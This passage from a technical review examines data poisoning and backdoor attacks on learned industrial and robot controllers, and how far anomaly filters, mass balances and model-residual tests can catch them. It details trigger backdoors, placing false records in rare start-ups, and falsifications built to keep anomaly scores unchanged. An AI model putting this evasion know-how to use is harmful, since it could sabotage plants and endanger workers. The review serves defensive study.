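IQL had the lowest score on clean data and the highest after the worst attack. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason is that IQL doesn't search for the action with the highest estimated value, so one inflated estimate is less likely to determine the policy it learns. The comparison covered only one task and four methods, so it is weak evidence for choosing IQL in a plant, but it suggests that an owner should compare methods on poisoned data as well as clean data.

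In the setting that hurt CQL most, random noise reduced its score from 3,718 to 3,152. Changing randomly chosen records in a harmful direction reduced it to 2,129. Making equal changes to the most surprising records reduced it to 929, and dividing the budget in proportion reduced it to 681. Most of the harm beyond that of random noise therefore came from the direction of the changes and the choice of records. Qiu and colleagues write that proportional changes beat equal ones in every setting, but proportional changes did slightly worse in one of the CQL settings.

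These attacks make a controller perform badly all the time, so a trial run might expose the problem. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *BAFFLE* that poisoned records can also plant a backdoor in offline reinforcement learning. They first trained a controller to perform as badly as possible, to learn which actions were harmful. They then replaced 10% of the records with ones that pair a trigger with a harmful action and a high reward.

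On three simulated robots and the driving simulator, nine learning methods lost an average of only 3.4% of their performance when the trigger was absent. When it appeared for 20 consecutive time steps, they lost an average of 47% to 65%, depending on the task. For the robots, the trigger was three speed readings at their median values. Each value was ordinary alone, so a similar combination might occur in a plant without an attacker.

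Gong and colleagues then trained the poisoned controllers further on clean data. Performance with the trigger present improved by 8.1% in the best case and got slightly worse in another. A plant that fine-tunes its controller every few months, instead of retraining it from scratch, might therefore keep such a backdoor for years.

### Copying a false valve position

Behavior cloning fits the recorded actions by least squares, so when several records share the same state, the best fit is the average of their actions. Imitation learning has no value estimate that a false record could inflate.

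Suppose operators have honestly set a valve to 40% at every start-up, and two of the 20 records now show 80%. The cloned controller will open the valve to

$$\frac{18\times40+2\times80}{20}=44\%$$

If the two false records instead fall among 10,000 records of steady operation, also at 40%, the result is

$$\frac{9{,}998\times40+2\times80}{10{,}000}=40.008\%$$

Where false data falls matters more than its share of the dataset. Whether the false rows are in the steady-operation or the start-up records, they make up 0.02% of the 10,020 rows in the combined dataset. During steady operation, their effect is too small to measure. At start-up, the controller feeds in 10% more than the operators ever did, if flow is proportional to the valve opening.

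Some imitation methods preserve alternative actions instead of averaging them, because people often perform the same task in different ways and the average of two good actions can be a bad one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, describes training objectives that do this. A controller trained this way on the 20 start-ups might open the valve to 40% nine times out of ten and to 80% the tenth time. A few test runs could easily miss the 80% opening.

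Accurate records also stop protecting the controller if the false ones share a feature that the accurate ones lack, which is why backdoors can work with so few false examples. Suppose both false records in the steady-state data show an outdoor temperature of 31.4 °C, which appears nowhere else. A flexible enough network can fit all 10,000 records by learning to output 80% at 31.4 °C and 40% at other temperatures. Adding another 10,000 accurate records would do little to correct this unless some of them came from days at 31.4 °C.

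A small error can also grow once the controller runs the plant. Behavior cloning trains on states that the operators reached. If the cloned controller makes a slightly wrong move, the plant enters a state that may have no example in the records. The next action is then less reliable, and the plant drifts further from the recorded states. As *Physical AI* notes, a low error on the recorded actions therefore doesn't guarantee success in operation.

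In a simple worst case, the controller has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the familiar states and can never return. Over a run of 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off course. Over 200 steps, it will spend about 19, nearly four times as many. If the controller could recover after one step, doubling the length of the run would only double the number of steps off course. An attacker who wants a run to fail may therefore need to corrupt just one early decision.

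In principle, false rewards don't harm plain behavior cloning, because its formula doesn't use them. In Pandian and Baheri's tests, they had little effect on cloning, but one reinforcement-learning method, BRAC, fell below −1,000 on two tasks. False actions did the most harm overall, but the comparison is not quite fair because the noise in the actions was 80% of their typical range, while the noise in the states was only 5% of their standard deviation.

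### Experiments with poisoned demonstrations

Since late 2025, several groups have poisoned the demonstrations that robots and vehicles learn from. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated racing car from images. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) taught a real, inexpensive robot arm to place a Lego brick on a square in response to a written instruction. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to sort screws and pack parts.

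In all three, the poisoned data linked a trigger to a wrong action:

| Experiment | False data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues, racing car | 2.31% of the images | Score of 839, compared with 841 for a clean model | Car accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% |
| Bühler and Schutera, small arm | 1 episode added to 320 | About 50% success, as before | 6.7% success |
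| Bühler and Schutera, small arm | 3 episodes added to 320 | About 50% success, as before | 0% success |
| Zhang and colleagues, industrial arms | 5 episodes, or 10% | 8 to 10 successes in 10 runs | Intended error in 8 to 10 of 10 runs |

The racing-car attack didn't change any recorded actions. Kalra and colleagues added a small red square to some images in which the driver was accelerating, so the network learned to associate the square with acceleration. Comparing the stored actions with a second record of the driver's commands would have shown no differences. In a plant, such a second record is a good defense against altered valve positions, but it can't reveal a false reading paired with a true valve position.

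The harm depended heavily on when the square appeared. When the researchers showed it at 100 randomly chosen moments, the average score fell from 833 to 795. When they chose moments at which the car clearly needed to do something other than accelerate, the average fell to −4,732, though results varied widely between runs. Accelerating does little harm on a straight road, but in a sharp turn it takes the car into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

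Only part of the drop in success that Bühler and Schutera report for a single false episode came from that episode. The trigger was an invented word in the instruction, and the word alone lowered the clean model's success from about 50% to 27.8%. The false episode lowered it further, to 6.7%. With three false episodes, the arm went to a fixed position instead of attempting the task. None of the 320 honest episodes contained the word, so they did not dilute the false ones.

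The industrial arms dropped a part while lifting it. The arms are allowed to make this motion, so limits on their position, speed or force wouldn't have prevented it. The triggers were common workshop objects placed in the camera's view. As in the *BAFFLE* experiments, further training on clean data helped little, and the attack still worked in three or four of five runs. Zhang and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and ten runs per task are too few to measure success rates precisely.

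Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a different job. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test attacks in which a trigger was meant to make a robot complete an entire task of the attacker's choice, such as picking up a cup instead of a bowl. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned and ordinary training on the mixed data, two existing attacks had average success rates of only 8% to 18%, depending on the robot model. They also reduced success on the normal tasks by 4 to 16 percentage points, which a careful owner might notice.

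Huang and colleagues raised the attacker's success rate to between 75% and 80%, but they controlled the training as well as the data. In ordinary training, the many clean demonstrations partly overrode what the network had learned from the false ones. An attacker who can only write to a plant's historian would face the same obstacle. They might make a start-up fail, but would probably find it much harder to make the controller carry out a specific harmful sequence of valve moves.

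### From robots to process plants

Most of these experiments used simulated robots, games or driving. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists backdoor attacks on robot control that researchers tested mainly in simulators. Results from simulators don't always hold on hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested earlier backdoor methods on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and they had limited effect. A trigger in the camera image changes only part of what such a robot measures. The data-center controller learned from rows of 108 signals and actions, so a trigger in one temperature reading might also have little influence.

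The scores may also exaggerate the harm to a plant. A run on Walker2D or Hopper ends when the robot falls over, so one bad move can forfeit all later reward. A reactor that runs 5 degrees too hot for an hour usually still makes some product. But early endings can't explain all of the losses, because HalfCheetah runs continue even if the robot tips over, and losses on HalfCheetah were just as high in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

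A large tank may take hours to overflow, whereas a walking robot can fall in a fraction of a second. The delay gives operators time to notice and switch to manual control, but it makes the cause harder to find, because the bad action may be hours old by the time the level looks wrong. A controller for a slow process also has to plan far ahead, so a false value affects what it learns about a longer stretch of earlier operation.

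**Existing control loops.** Many learned controllers only choose setpoints, which conventional loops then maintain. These loops can return the plant to familiar states after a bad decision, which slows the growth of errors in an imitating controller. Safety systems add a limit that doesn't depend on the training data. The protection is weaker where the learned controller moves equipment directly, as the one in the data center does. Conventional loops can also hide a small fault. If a cloned controller opens a feed valve to 44% and a level controller compensates by opening the outlet, the level stays normal, so operators have no reason to investigate.

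**Physical constraints.** *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that realistic false data in a plant must satisfy process and physical constraints, which rules out many of the changes used against image classifiers. A red square in an image of a road, for example, contradicts nothing else in the image. The constraints help the defender if someone knows them and checks the data against them. An attacker who plants a trigger in the training data must also make it appear in the plant's live measurements.

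When a plant runs in a narrow operating range, its logs contain thousands of nearly identical steady-state records, which dilute false ones, as in the valve example. But if a planted record shows an action that no honest operator ever tried, no true record contradicts it. Even a controller such as HOFLON, which avoids unfamiliar actions, may then choose that action.

False data that makes up a tiny share of a historian can be a large share of its examples of a rare maneuver, such as a start-up. If a plant has 20 recorded start-ups, each filling 200 rows at five-minute intervals, one false start-up is 5% of the start-up examples but only about 0.2% of a single year's rows. The rarity of start-ups also makes the controller harder to test. Researchers can run a robot a hundred times in an afternoon, but a plant may start up only twice a year, and its owner can't accept several failures to find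 out how often the controller goes wrong.

The differences help the defender in steady operation, where unpoisoned records are plentiful and other control loops correct mistakes, but they help the attacker during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets.

Preprint searches turned up no experiment that poisoned the training data of an offline reinforcement learner or an imitating controller on any process-control benchmark, though engineering journals may contain one. The natural benchmark for such an experiment is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare control and fault-detection methods.

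Tennessee Eastman would suit such a test because it has several operating modes. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) points out that a model trained on some modes may fail in another because the data's statistics differ between modes. An experimenter could place the same number of false records first in a mode with abundant data and then in a rare transition between modes, and measure how much more damage they do in the transition.

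## What can anomaly filtering catch in a recorded dataset?

Anomaly filtering means scoring each record or stretch of records for anomalies and setting aside those that score above a threshold before training. Engineers already do a mild version of this when they clean data for ordinary faults such as broken wires and frozen transmitters. Unlike operators watching live readings, they can compare a value with later ones as well as earlier ones and average over months, but they can't check a year-old reading by looking in the tank.

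Filters differ mainly in how much knowledge of the plant they require, from almost none for a limit on one temperature to a good deal for a test of whether the whole dataset fits a model. Some false datasets pass even the model test.

### Limits on a single tag

The simplest filter gives each tag a minimum, a maximum and perhaps a maximum rate of change. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) tested four simple checks: the range of a tag, its rate of change, the time it stays at one value, and how often each value occurs within a fixed window. For each check, they took the lowest and highest figures from attack-free records, then widened the band by half its width on each side. If a level had ranged from 500 to 800 mm in those records, the alarm would sound below 350 or above 950 mm.

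Researchers tried the checks on the SWaT water plant's records, which contain 36 labeled attacks by their count. They left out seven of the 51 signals because these no longer behaved as they had during the attack-free period.

| Check | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of attack time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 23 | 9 | 81% |
| Rate of change | 25 | 64 | Under 1% |
| Time without change | 14 | 4 | 75% |
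| Frequency of values | 13 | 0 | 72% |
| All four together | 27 | 23 | 87% |

(The bottom row has fewer false alarms than the others add up to because overlapping alarms merge into one.)

Twelve detectors that were more complicated, most of them neural networks, found 25 attacks on average, and the best found 32. The four simple checks found 64% of the attacks on a water distribution testbed and 86% on a power generation testbed. They found only 22% on a third testbed, partly because some of the attacks there were network scans that did not affect the process.

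For cleaning training data, the last column matters more than the first. The rate check detected more attacks than any other single check but flagged almost none of their duration, because it responds only to jumps, such as those when a false value appears and disappears. Deleting only the flagged rows would leave nearly all of the false stretch in the dataset. The jumps are still useful as markers if the analyst inspects everything between them.

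These results overstate how well filters would catch poisoned records. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020), which counts 41 SWaT attacks rather than 36, says the attackers wanted to disrupt the plant. Wolsing and colleagues point out that many of the attacks push values far outside their normal range or freeze them. Someone who poisons records has no reason to do either. Any sensible range limit would have allowed the Berkshire plant's offset of 0.5 ppm, the 0.5% changes that destabilized the simulated three-tank system, and probably most of the changes of a few percent in the experiments by Russo and Proutiere.

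Historian compression weakens the checks further. Suppose the stored points are an hour apart and someone raises one by 60 cm. The export then climbs by 1 cm a minute for an hour and falls at the same rate for the next, which is ordinary for many tanks. Wolsing and colleagues applied the check for values that stay the same too long only to tags with at most ten distinct values, such as valve positions, because they couldn't define a steady state for a noisy sensor. It would therefore miss a level transmitter that froze for six hours. Extending the check to levels would cause constant false alarms in a compressed export, where genuine readings also stay flat.

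### Agreement between tags

Plants often install two or three transmitters on an important vessel. If two of them measure the same level and each has random errors with a standard deviation of 3 mm, their difference has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt2\approx4.2$ mm. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the two readings differ by about 13 mm.

A constant falsification of 5 mm in one transmitter passes this test at every reading. But the average difference over a day of one-minute readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 mm if the errors are independent, so a 5 mm shift is easy to find in recorded data. Such a shift doesn't prove tampering, because calibration alone can make two transmitters differ by several millimeters for years. A change in the average difference deserves attention when it occurs on a date for which the maintenance log shows no work on either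 instrument.

If two transmitters measuring the same quantity disagree, the analyst can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. A third can show which one it is. Comparing readings won't reveal tampering if someone makes the same change to all of them, which is easier to do in the historian than in the field.

A filter can also check different kinds of measurement against each other. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, describes a method that learns rules, called invariants, from attack-free records of a water tank. One rule is that whenever the inlet valve is open, the level is below the maximum. A record that shows an open valve and a full tank breaks this rule, even though each value is normal on its own. Engineers can write many of these rules themselves, because the plant's control logic enforces them.

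Rules like this are coarse because, to apply them, software usually has to convert continuous readings into labels such as "normal" and "high". Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* lists this step as a weakness of current products, citing researchers at RWTH Aachen University. Changing a reading from 500 to 700 mm breaks no rule if both values count as normal.

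### Mass and energy balances

Chemical engineers have a more precise way to check tags against each other. In a steady process without leaks, whatever flows into a unit flows out again, so the readings around it should balance, though they never do exactly because every meter has errors. Data reconciliation finds the smallest adjustments that make the readings balance, and gross-error detection tests whether those adjustments are too large to be ordinary meter errors.

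Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the standard method. Let $y_i$ be the measured flows, $\hat y_i$ the adjusted ones and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of each meter's error. Each row of the matrix $C$ holds one balance, with inflows counted as positive and outflows as negative. Reconciliation solves

$$\min_{\hat y}\;\sum_i\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\hat y=0$$

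The global test uses the smallest achievable sum as its statistic. If all errors are ordinary and normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent balances, so engineers can choose a limit that data without false values exceeds only 5% of the time. The nodal test divides the imbalance at each unit by that imbalance's standard deviation, which helps locate the problem.

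One of Tamhane and Mah's examples is a unit with two streams in and two out. The meters read 0.186, 4.794, 1.230 and 3.880, in thousands of pound-moles per hour. The streams contain three chemical components in known proportions, which gives three balances. The test statistic comes to about 8.5, just above the 5% limit of 7.8, so at least one reading looks wrong. To find it, they describe leaving out one reading at a time and repeating the test:

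| Reading left out | Test statistic | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Stream 1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Stream 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Stream 3 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Stream 4 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Leaving out the reading for either stream 2 or stream 3 removes the discrepancy. Either the stream 2 reading is almost 6% too low or the stream 3 reading is about 6% too high. An analyst can't tell which from the balances alone and needs other evidence, such as a calibration report, to correct the record.

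False readings pass the test if they satisfy the balances, as the grid meter readings did when someone falsified them in proportion. In this example, that means changing all four flows by the same percentage. If the plant measured only total flow and not composition, there would be only one balance, and raising one inflow and one outflow by the same amount would satisfy it. Each additional independent balance leaves fewer ways to falsify the data unnoticed.

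Unmeasured streams reduce the number of usable checks, because an unknown flow can explain an imbalance at the units it connects. Tamhane and Mah describe a network of ten units and 16 streams, six of them unmeasured, in which only five of the ten balances remain usable. One of the ten measured flows drops out of all five, so a false value for it in the historian would not disturb any of them. A plant's owner can work out in advance which tags no balance can check, and should protect those in some other way.

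The steady-state assumption is a bigger obstacle for the records that matter most, such as those from start-ups. Tanks are filling and equipment is heating up, so inflow and outflow differ even when the data are accurate. The analyst then has to add a term to the balance for what accumulates in the unit and calculate it from level or temperature readings, which someone may also have falsified.

Small falsifications are easier to detect in long records because their effects accumulate. If someone lowers a recorded inflow of 100 m³/h by 0.5%, the change is invisible at any moment, but after a day the tank contains 12 m³ more than the flow records can explain. In a tank with a cross-section of 20 m², that is 60 cm of level. Calibration error limits this test. A meter that reads 0.5% low because it is poorly calibrated produces the same discrepancy, so the analyst has to tolerate errors of that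 size and can't detect smaller falsifications.

Reconciliation can also introduce errors. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that the method assumes no systematic errors, so an undetected one biases the reconciled values. In the example above, reconciling all four readings without removing the suspect one would lower stream 3 by about 5%, even if stream 3 were correct. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* says to expect better estimates than the raw measurements only if the balances are right and the errors fit the assumptions. If a plant stores only reconciled values, every balance in its historian closes exactly, so nobody can repeat the test later. Anyone who plans to filter for false data should keep the raw readings.

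Engineers developed these balance checks to find faults. Tamhane and Mah attribute gross errors to miscalibrated or broken instruments and to unsuspected leaks, which make accurate readings fail the check. A person with write access can also adjust the readings of related meters to agree with a false one, which a broken meter can't do. The closest test of balance checks against deliberate falsification comes from work on power grids, where the attack succeeded.

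### Residuals from a fitted model

Balances relate readings taken at about the same time. A model of the plant's dynamics also relates each reading to the next, so an analyst can fit the model to the records and examine the residuals.

A single false reading produces a recognizable pair of residuals. In the example tank, $x(k+1)=0.9\,x(k)+u(k)$, if someone raises one stored level by 10 cm, the residual at that reading is +10 cm, because the model still predicts the true level from the correct previous reading. At the next step, the model starts from a level that is 10 cm too high and predicts 9 cm too much, so the residual is −9 cm. Ordinary noise rarely produces such pairs repeatedly.

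Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, turned observations like this into three tests:

- **Size.** If engineers know how noisy the process is, they can test whether the residuals are larger or smaller than that noise would produce. Russo proved that changes made without knowledge of the noise can't reduce the expected size of the residuals, and they usually increase it.
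- **Correlation.** In a well-fitting model with random process noise, one residual says nothing about the next. Altered states tend to produce correlated neighbors, as in the tank.
- **Influence of the inputs.** A model that uses the recorded control actions should predict much better than one that ignores them. If it doesn't, the recorded actions may be false.

The third test catches a falsification that inspecting the inputs alone could not reveal. In a simulated system with one state, Russo replaced the true inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. The false inputs were unrelated to the system's behavior, so the estimated effect of the input shrank toward zero as the dataset grew. The test statistic for the inputs' influence was 7 with 15 unaltered samples and 233 with 1,000, but it stayed below 1 with the replaced inputs.

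He then simulated two kinds of attacker against a system with four states. One made the residuals as large as possible within a limit on the overall size of the changes. The residual test detected this attack even when the limit was tight, so it can catch some small changes.

The other attacker also kept the size of the residuals, their correlations and the apparent influence of the inputs within 5% of their values in the unaltered data. With 500 samples, the average error in spectral norm was about 2 for the fitted state matrix $A$ and about 0.15 for the input matrix $B$. Checks of the residuals and their correlations found no anomaly, and neither did a search for outliers. These tests can therefore miss this kind of tampering, but the attacker needed the complete dataset and the freedom to change both states and inputs, which an ordinary intruder may not have.

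Russo concludes that a defender needs prior knowledge of the system, as well as statistical tests that don't depend on that knowledge in case it is wrong. Such tests are harder to apply to historian data than his simulations suggest. His test of the input statistics assumes that engineers chose the inputs at random, as they would in an experiment, but most recorded valve positions are a controller's or operator's response to the plant. His residual test relies on the size of the noise, much of which is removed by compression.

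### The mirrored tank

Some false datasets fit a model exactly as well as the honest one. The example tank shows the simplest case. Suppose someone reverses the sign of every recorded deviation, so that a level 10 cm above target appears in the records as 10 cm below, and leaves the valve actions alone:

| Step | Valve action $u$ | True deviation | Recorded deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 10 | −10 |
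| 1 | +2 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | −3 | 6.5 | −6.5 |
| 3 | – | 2.85 | −2.85 |

Multiplying the tank's equation by −1 shows what the false records describe. With $\tilde x=-x$,

$$\tilde x(k+1)=0.9\,\tilde x(k)-u(k)$$

This is a valid model of a tank whose valve works backward. The records fit it exactly, so every residual is zero, as in the genuine dataset. An engineer who wants the deviation to halve at each step needs $0.9-K=0.5$ and picks $u=+0.4x$. On the real tank, this controller multiplies the deviation by $0.9+0.4=1.3$ at each step. A level 10 cm too high is 13 cm too high one step later and about 138 cm too high after ten.

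Checking the stability of a fitted model exposes the large shift that Digge and colleagues studied, but it doesn't help here, because the apparent tank still has the stable coefficient 0.9. Anyone who knows that opening the inlet raises the level will see at once that the fitted model has the valve's effect backward.

Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, worked out the general case. Their anomaly score is the smallest weighted sum of squared residuals that any plausible model can achieve on the data:

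$$S=\min_{A,B}\sum_k (x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the process noise, and the minimum covers all the models that the designer considers possible. Replacing every recorded state $x$ with $Tx$, where $T$ is a fixed matrix, changes the coordinates. The new records fit the model with $TAT^{-1}$ in place of $A$ and $TB$ in place of $B$, and each residual $r$ becomes $Tr$. The score stays the same if $T$ preserves every residual's weighted length and the designer would find the new model as plausible as the old one. When all the noise components are independent and equally strong, the matrices that preserve length are rotations and reflections. The mirrored tank is a one-dimensional reflection.

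They also proved that, among all the ways to multiply the states by a matrix and add an offset, even if both vary over time, only these fixed changes of coordinates preserve the score for every possible dataset. Adding a constant offset can change the score because the model has no constant term to absorb it.

The plant in the numerical test was a simulated suspension system with four states and two inputs, and the designer had 15 noise-free samples. The table compares the coordinate change with random noise and with Sasahara's earlier method, which limits only how far each value may move. The spectral radius is for the real system under the new controller.

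| Change to the records | Spectral radius | Anomaly score | Total size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | About 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
| Earlier method, small limit | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Earlier method, large limit | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Coordinate change | 2.674 | About $2\times10^{-23}$ | 23.2 |

At a spectral radius of 2.674, the system would go out of control within a few 0.1-second steps, so any trial run would show that something was wrong with the controller, although the score would still not identify the data as false.

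The conditions heavily favor the attacker, who knows the true model, the design method and the anomaly score, and can alter every state measurement while the plant collects the data. The designer will accept any $A$ and any $B$. With real data, noise would also give the honest records a score well above zero, though a coordinate change that preserved the noise would still leave that score unchanged.

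Small changes that kept the residual score low did little harm. When Tsuboi and colleagues also required the attacker to keep the altered data close to the original, the spectral radius fell to 1.657 at a total change of 15.6 and to 0.990, which is stable, at 9.0. The earlier method destabilized the system with a change of only 1.5, but it produced a high residual score. Checking the residual score therefore constrains the attacker, who in this test had to make large changes to do harm unnoticed. Large changes are more likely to violate a range limit or contradict a second record.

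Knowledge of the plant's structure also helps. The proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about $B$, which is false if the designer knows the direction in which each valve acts. Knowing these directions doesn't expose every coordinate change in a larger plant, because a modest rotation may leave all the signs in $B$ unchanged. But a rotation also mixes tags, and if it mixes the levels of two tanks that no pipe connects, each tank appears to influence the other. An engineer who knows the piping can then rule out the fitted model.

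### An honest dataset from another plant

A better score would still not guarantee detection. Shinohara and colleagues proved that, for noise-free linear plants, no test of the dataset alone is certain to detect poisoning, even if the defender knows that the attacker could alter only one recorded output. Their proof constructs two plants that yield identical files, one accurate and the other falsified.

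Start with an honest plant whose sensors record the outputs $y_1,y_2,\dots$, and assume that $y_2$ is not always zero. Imagine a second plant with the same dynamics and the same inputs. It differs only in sensor 1, which reads $y_1+\alpha y_2$ for some number $\alpha$ above zero. An attacker at the second plant subtracts $\alpha y_2$ from the stored readings of sensor 1, and the file then contains

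$$(y_1+\alpha y_2)-\alpha y_2=y_1$$

All the other outputs agree, so the two files are identical. Any program that reads only the file must return the same result for both. It will either miss the poisoning or raise a false alarm at the unpoisoned plant.

For example, suppose sensor 1 measures a tank's level and sensor 2 measures the inflow. At the first plant, the level transmitter is accurate. At the second, it sits next to the inlet and reads 2 cm too high for every cubic meter per hour of inflow, and someone has removed exactly that error from the stored readings. An engineer who designs a controller from the file will assume that the live transmitter shows the true level. At the second plant, with an inflow of 20 m³/h, the transmitter will read 40 cm too high, and the controller will hold the tank 40 cm too low.

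Shinohara and colleagues applied this construction to a simulated inverted pendulum on a cart. They subtracted the cart's recorded position from its recorded velocity in a dataset of 120 samples. A conventional data-enabled predictive controller that used the false records diverged in all 20 trials.

Information from outside the file helps. Shinohara and colleagues mention a long enough period known to be free of attacks, a known relation between the sensors and the plant's state, and true live measurements.

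A controller that rebuilds doubtful records from live measurements also reveals what someone changed. While the plant runs, the controller learns how the doubtful outputs depend on the control actions and the protected outputs. It then applies this relation to the old control actions and protected outputs to calculate what the doubtful records should have contained, and subtracts the result from what the historian holds. If there is no noise and the plant has not changed, the difference is exactly the falsification. In a real plant, the reconstruction would be approximate, and a valve replaced between the old records and the new measurements could also produce a difference.

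The proposition rules out certainty, but an analyst can still judge one explanation more likely than another. An engineer who thinks it implausible that a level transmitter would respond to inflow has good reason to trust the file. That judgment rests on knowledge of transmitters that can't be learned from the dataset.

### How many alarms can people check?

Filters that catch subtle falsifications need tight thresholds, and tight thresholds flag honest data. Suppose a filter raises a false alarm on 0.1% of honest samples. One year of minute data from 500 tags then produces

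$$500\times525{,}600\times0.001\approx263{,}000$$

false alarms. At one minute each, checking them would take about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time. If 1,000 samples in that year really were false and the filter caught 900 of them, about one flagged sample in 293 would be a true detection.

Deleting everything the filter flags avoids the work but costs more data than the 0.1% suggests. A training row normally contains all the tags at one moment. If the analyst drops a row whenever any of its 500 values is flagged, and the false alarms are independent, the share of rows lost is

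$$1-0.999^{500}\approx39\%$$

A looser threshold sharply reduces the number of alarms. If the noise is normally distributed, an alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a threshold of about 3.3 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 4.4 cuts the rate to 0.001%, or about 2,600 alarms a year, but lets through falsifications a third larger. Real plant data contains more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual number of alarms would probably be higher.

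Grouping flagged samples also helps, because one frozen transmitter can produce thousands of them. When Wolsing and colleagues counted each unbroken alarm once, the four simple checks on the SWaT data raised 23 false alarms in four days. At that rate, even this small testbed with 44 monitored signals would produce about 2,100 false alarms a year.

False alarms in a plant tend to cluster in start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when genuine readings look least like the rest of the data. A filter that deletes unusual records will therefore remove many of the rare maneuvers that a controller most needs to learn from. In offline reinforcement learning experiments by Zhou and colleagues, deleting rare sequences was itself harmful.

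Reviewing those periods by hand is feasible. Twenty start-ups of 200 rows each, with 500 tags per row, contain 2 million samples. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or perhaps several times that because start-ups are unusual. Someone who knows the plant could check 2,000 alarms against the shift logs and maintenance records in about a week.

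## Can the anomaly detector be corrupted by the same records?

Most anomaly detectors learn what normal operation looks like from the plant's own history, so they also learn from any falsified records in it. Even the simple range check has this weakness, because it takes its limits from records that engineers assume are free of attacks. In the earlier example of a level that had ranged from 500 to 800 mm, one planted reading of 1,000 mm would widen the alarm limits from 350–950 mm to 250–1,250 mm.

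More complicated detectors usually depend on the same assumption. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLEANet* that existing unsupervised methods for data with many signals assume clean training data.

A corrupted detector matters more when the controller learns from the same export. If false records show operators opening a feed valve to 80% at start-up, a controller trained to imitate the operators may copy the move, and a detector trained on the same rows may accept it as normal.

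### How an autoencoder learns what is normal

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Because it can't store everything, it has to rely on regularities in the data, such as a level that rises while the inlet valve is open. Engineers train it on records they believe to be normal. The detector then raises an alarm when it rebuilds a new set of readings $x$ badly:

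$$\lVert x-f(x)\rVert>\tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the rebuilt version and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold.

Suppose a plant never runs with the inlet open and the tank full. If the sensors report that state, the network will probably reconstruct a lower tank level, and the large error will set off the alarm. But if the training data contain planted rows showing that state, training reduces the error on those rows too, and the alarm may not go off. Planted rows can also raise the threshold $\tau$ if engineers set it just above the largest errors in the training data.

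### Eleven detectors and a contaminated archive

Records from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) plant are a common test for such detectors. They contain one reading per second, and each recorded attack is meant to cause a physical effect, such as making a tank overflow by reporting a falsely low level.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, researchers at Ontario Tech University trained 11 detectors on contaminated SWaT data. They added randomly chosen attack rows to the normal training data, added the attack rows closest to the average normal row, or added random noise to some of the normal rows. The added or altered rows equaled 1% to 10% of the clean training set. The researchers always set the alarm threshold on separate, uncontaminated labeled data.

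They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of attack samples flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Attacks make up 12.14% of the samples, so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.22.

| Detector | What it relies on | Attack samples missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
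|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilding 30-second sequences | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training rows | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby training rows | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding single rows | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
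| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around the training data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The main directions of variation | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How common each signal's value is | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detection | Distance to large clusters | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a row | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
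| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed center | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

At their worst, the three detectors that compare a row with its neighbors scored about the same as flagging every row. Small amounts of contamination caused most of the drop. When attack rows made up only 1% of the training set, the nearest-neighbors score fell from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44.

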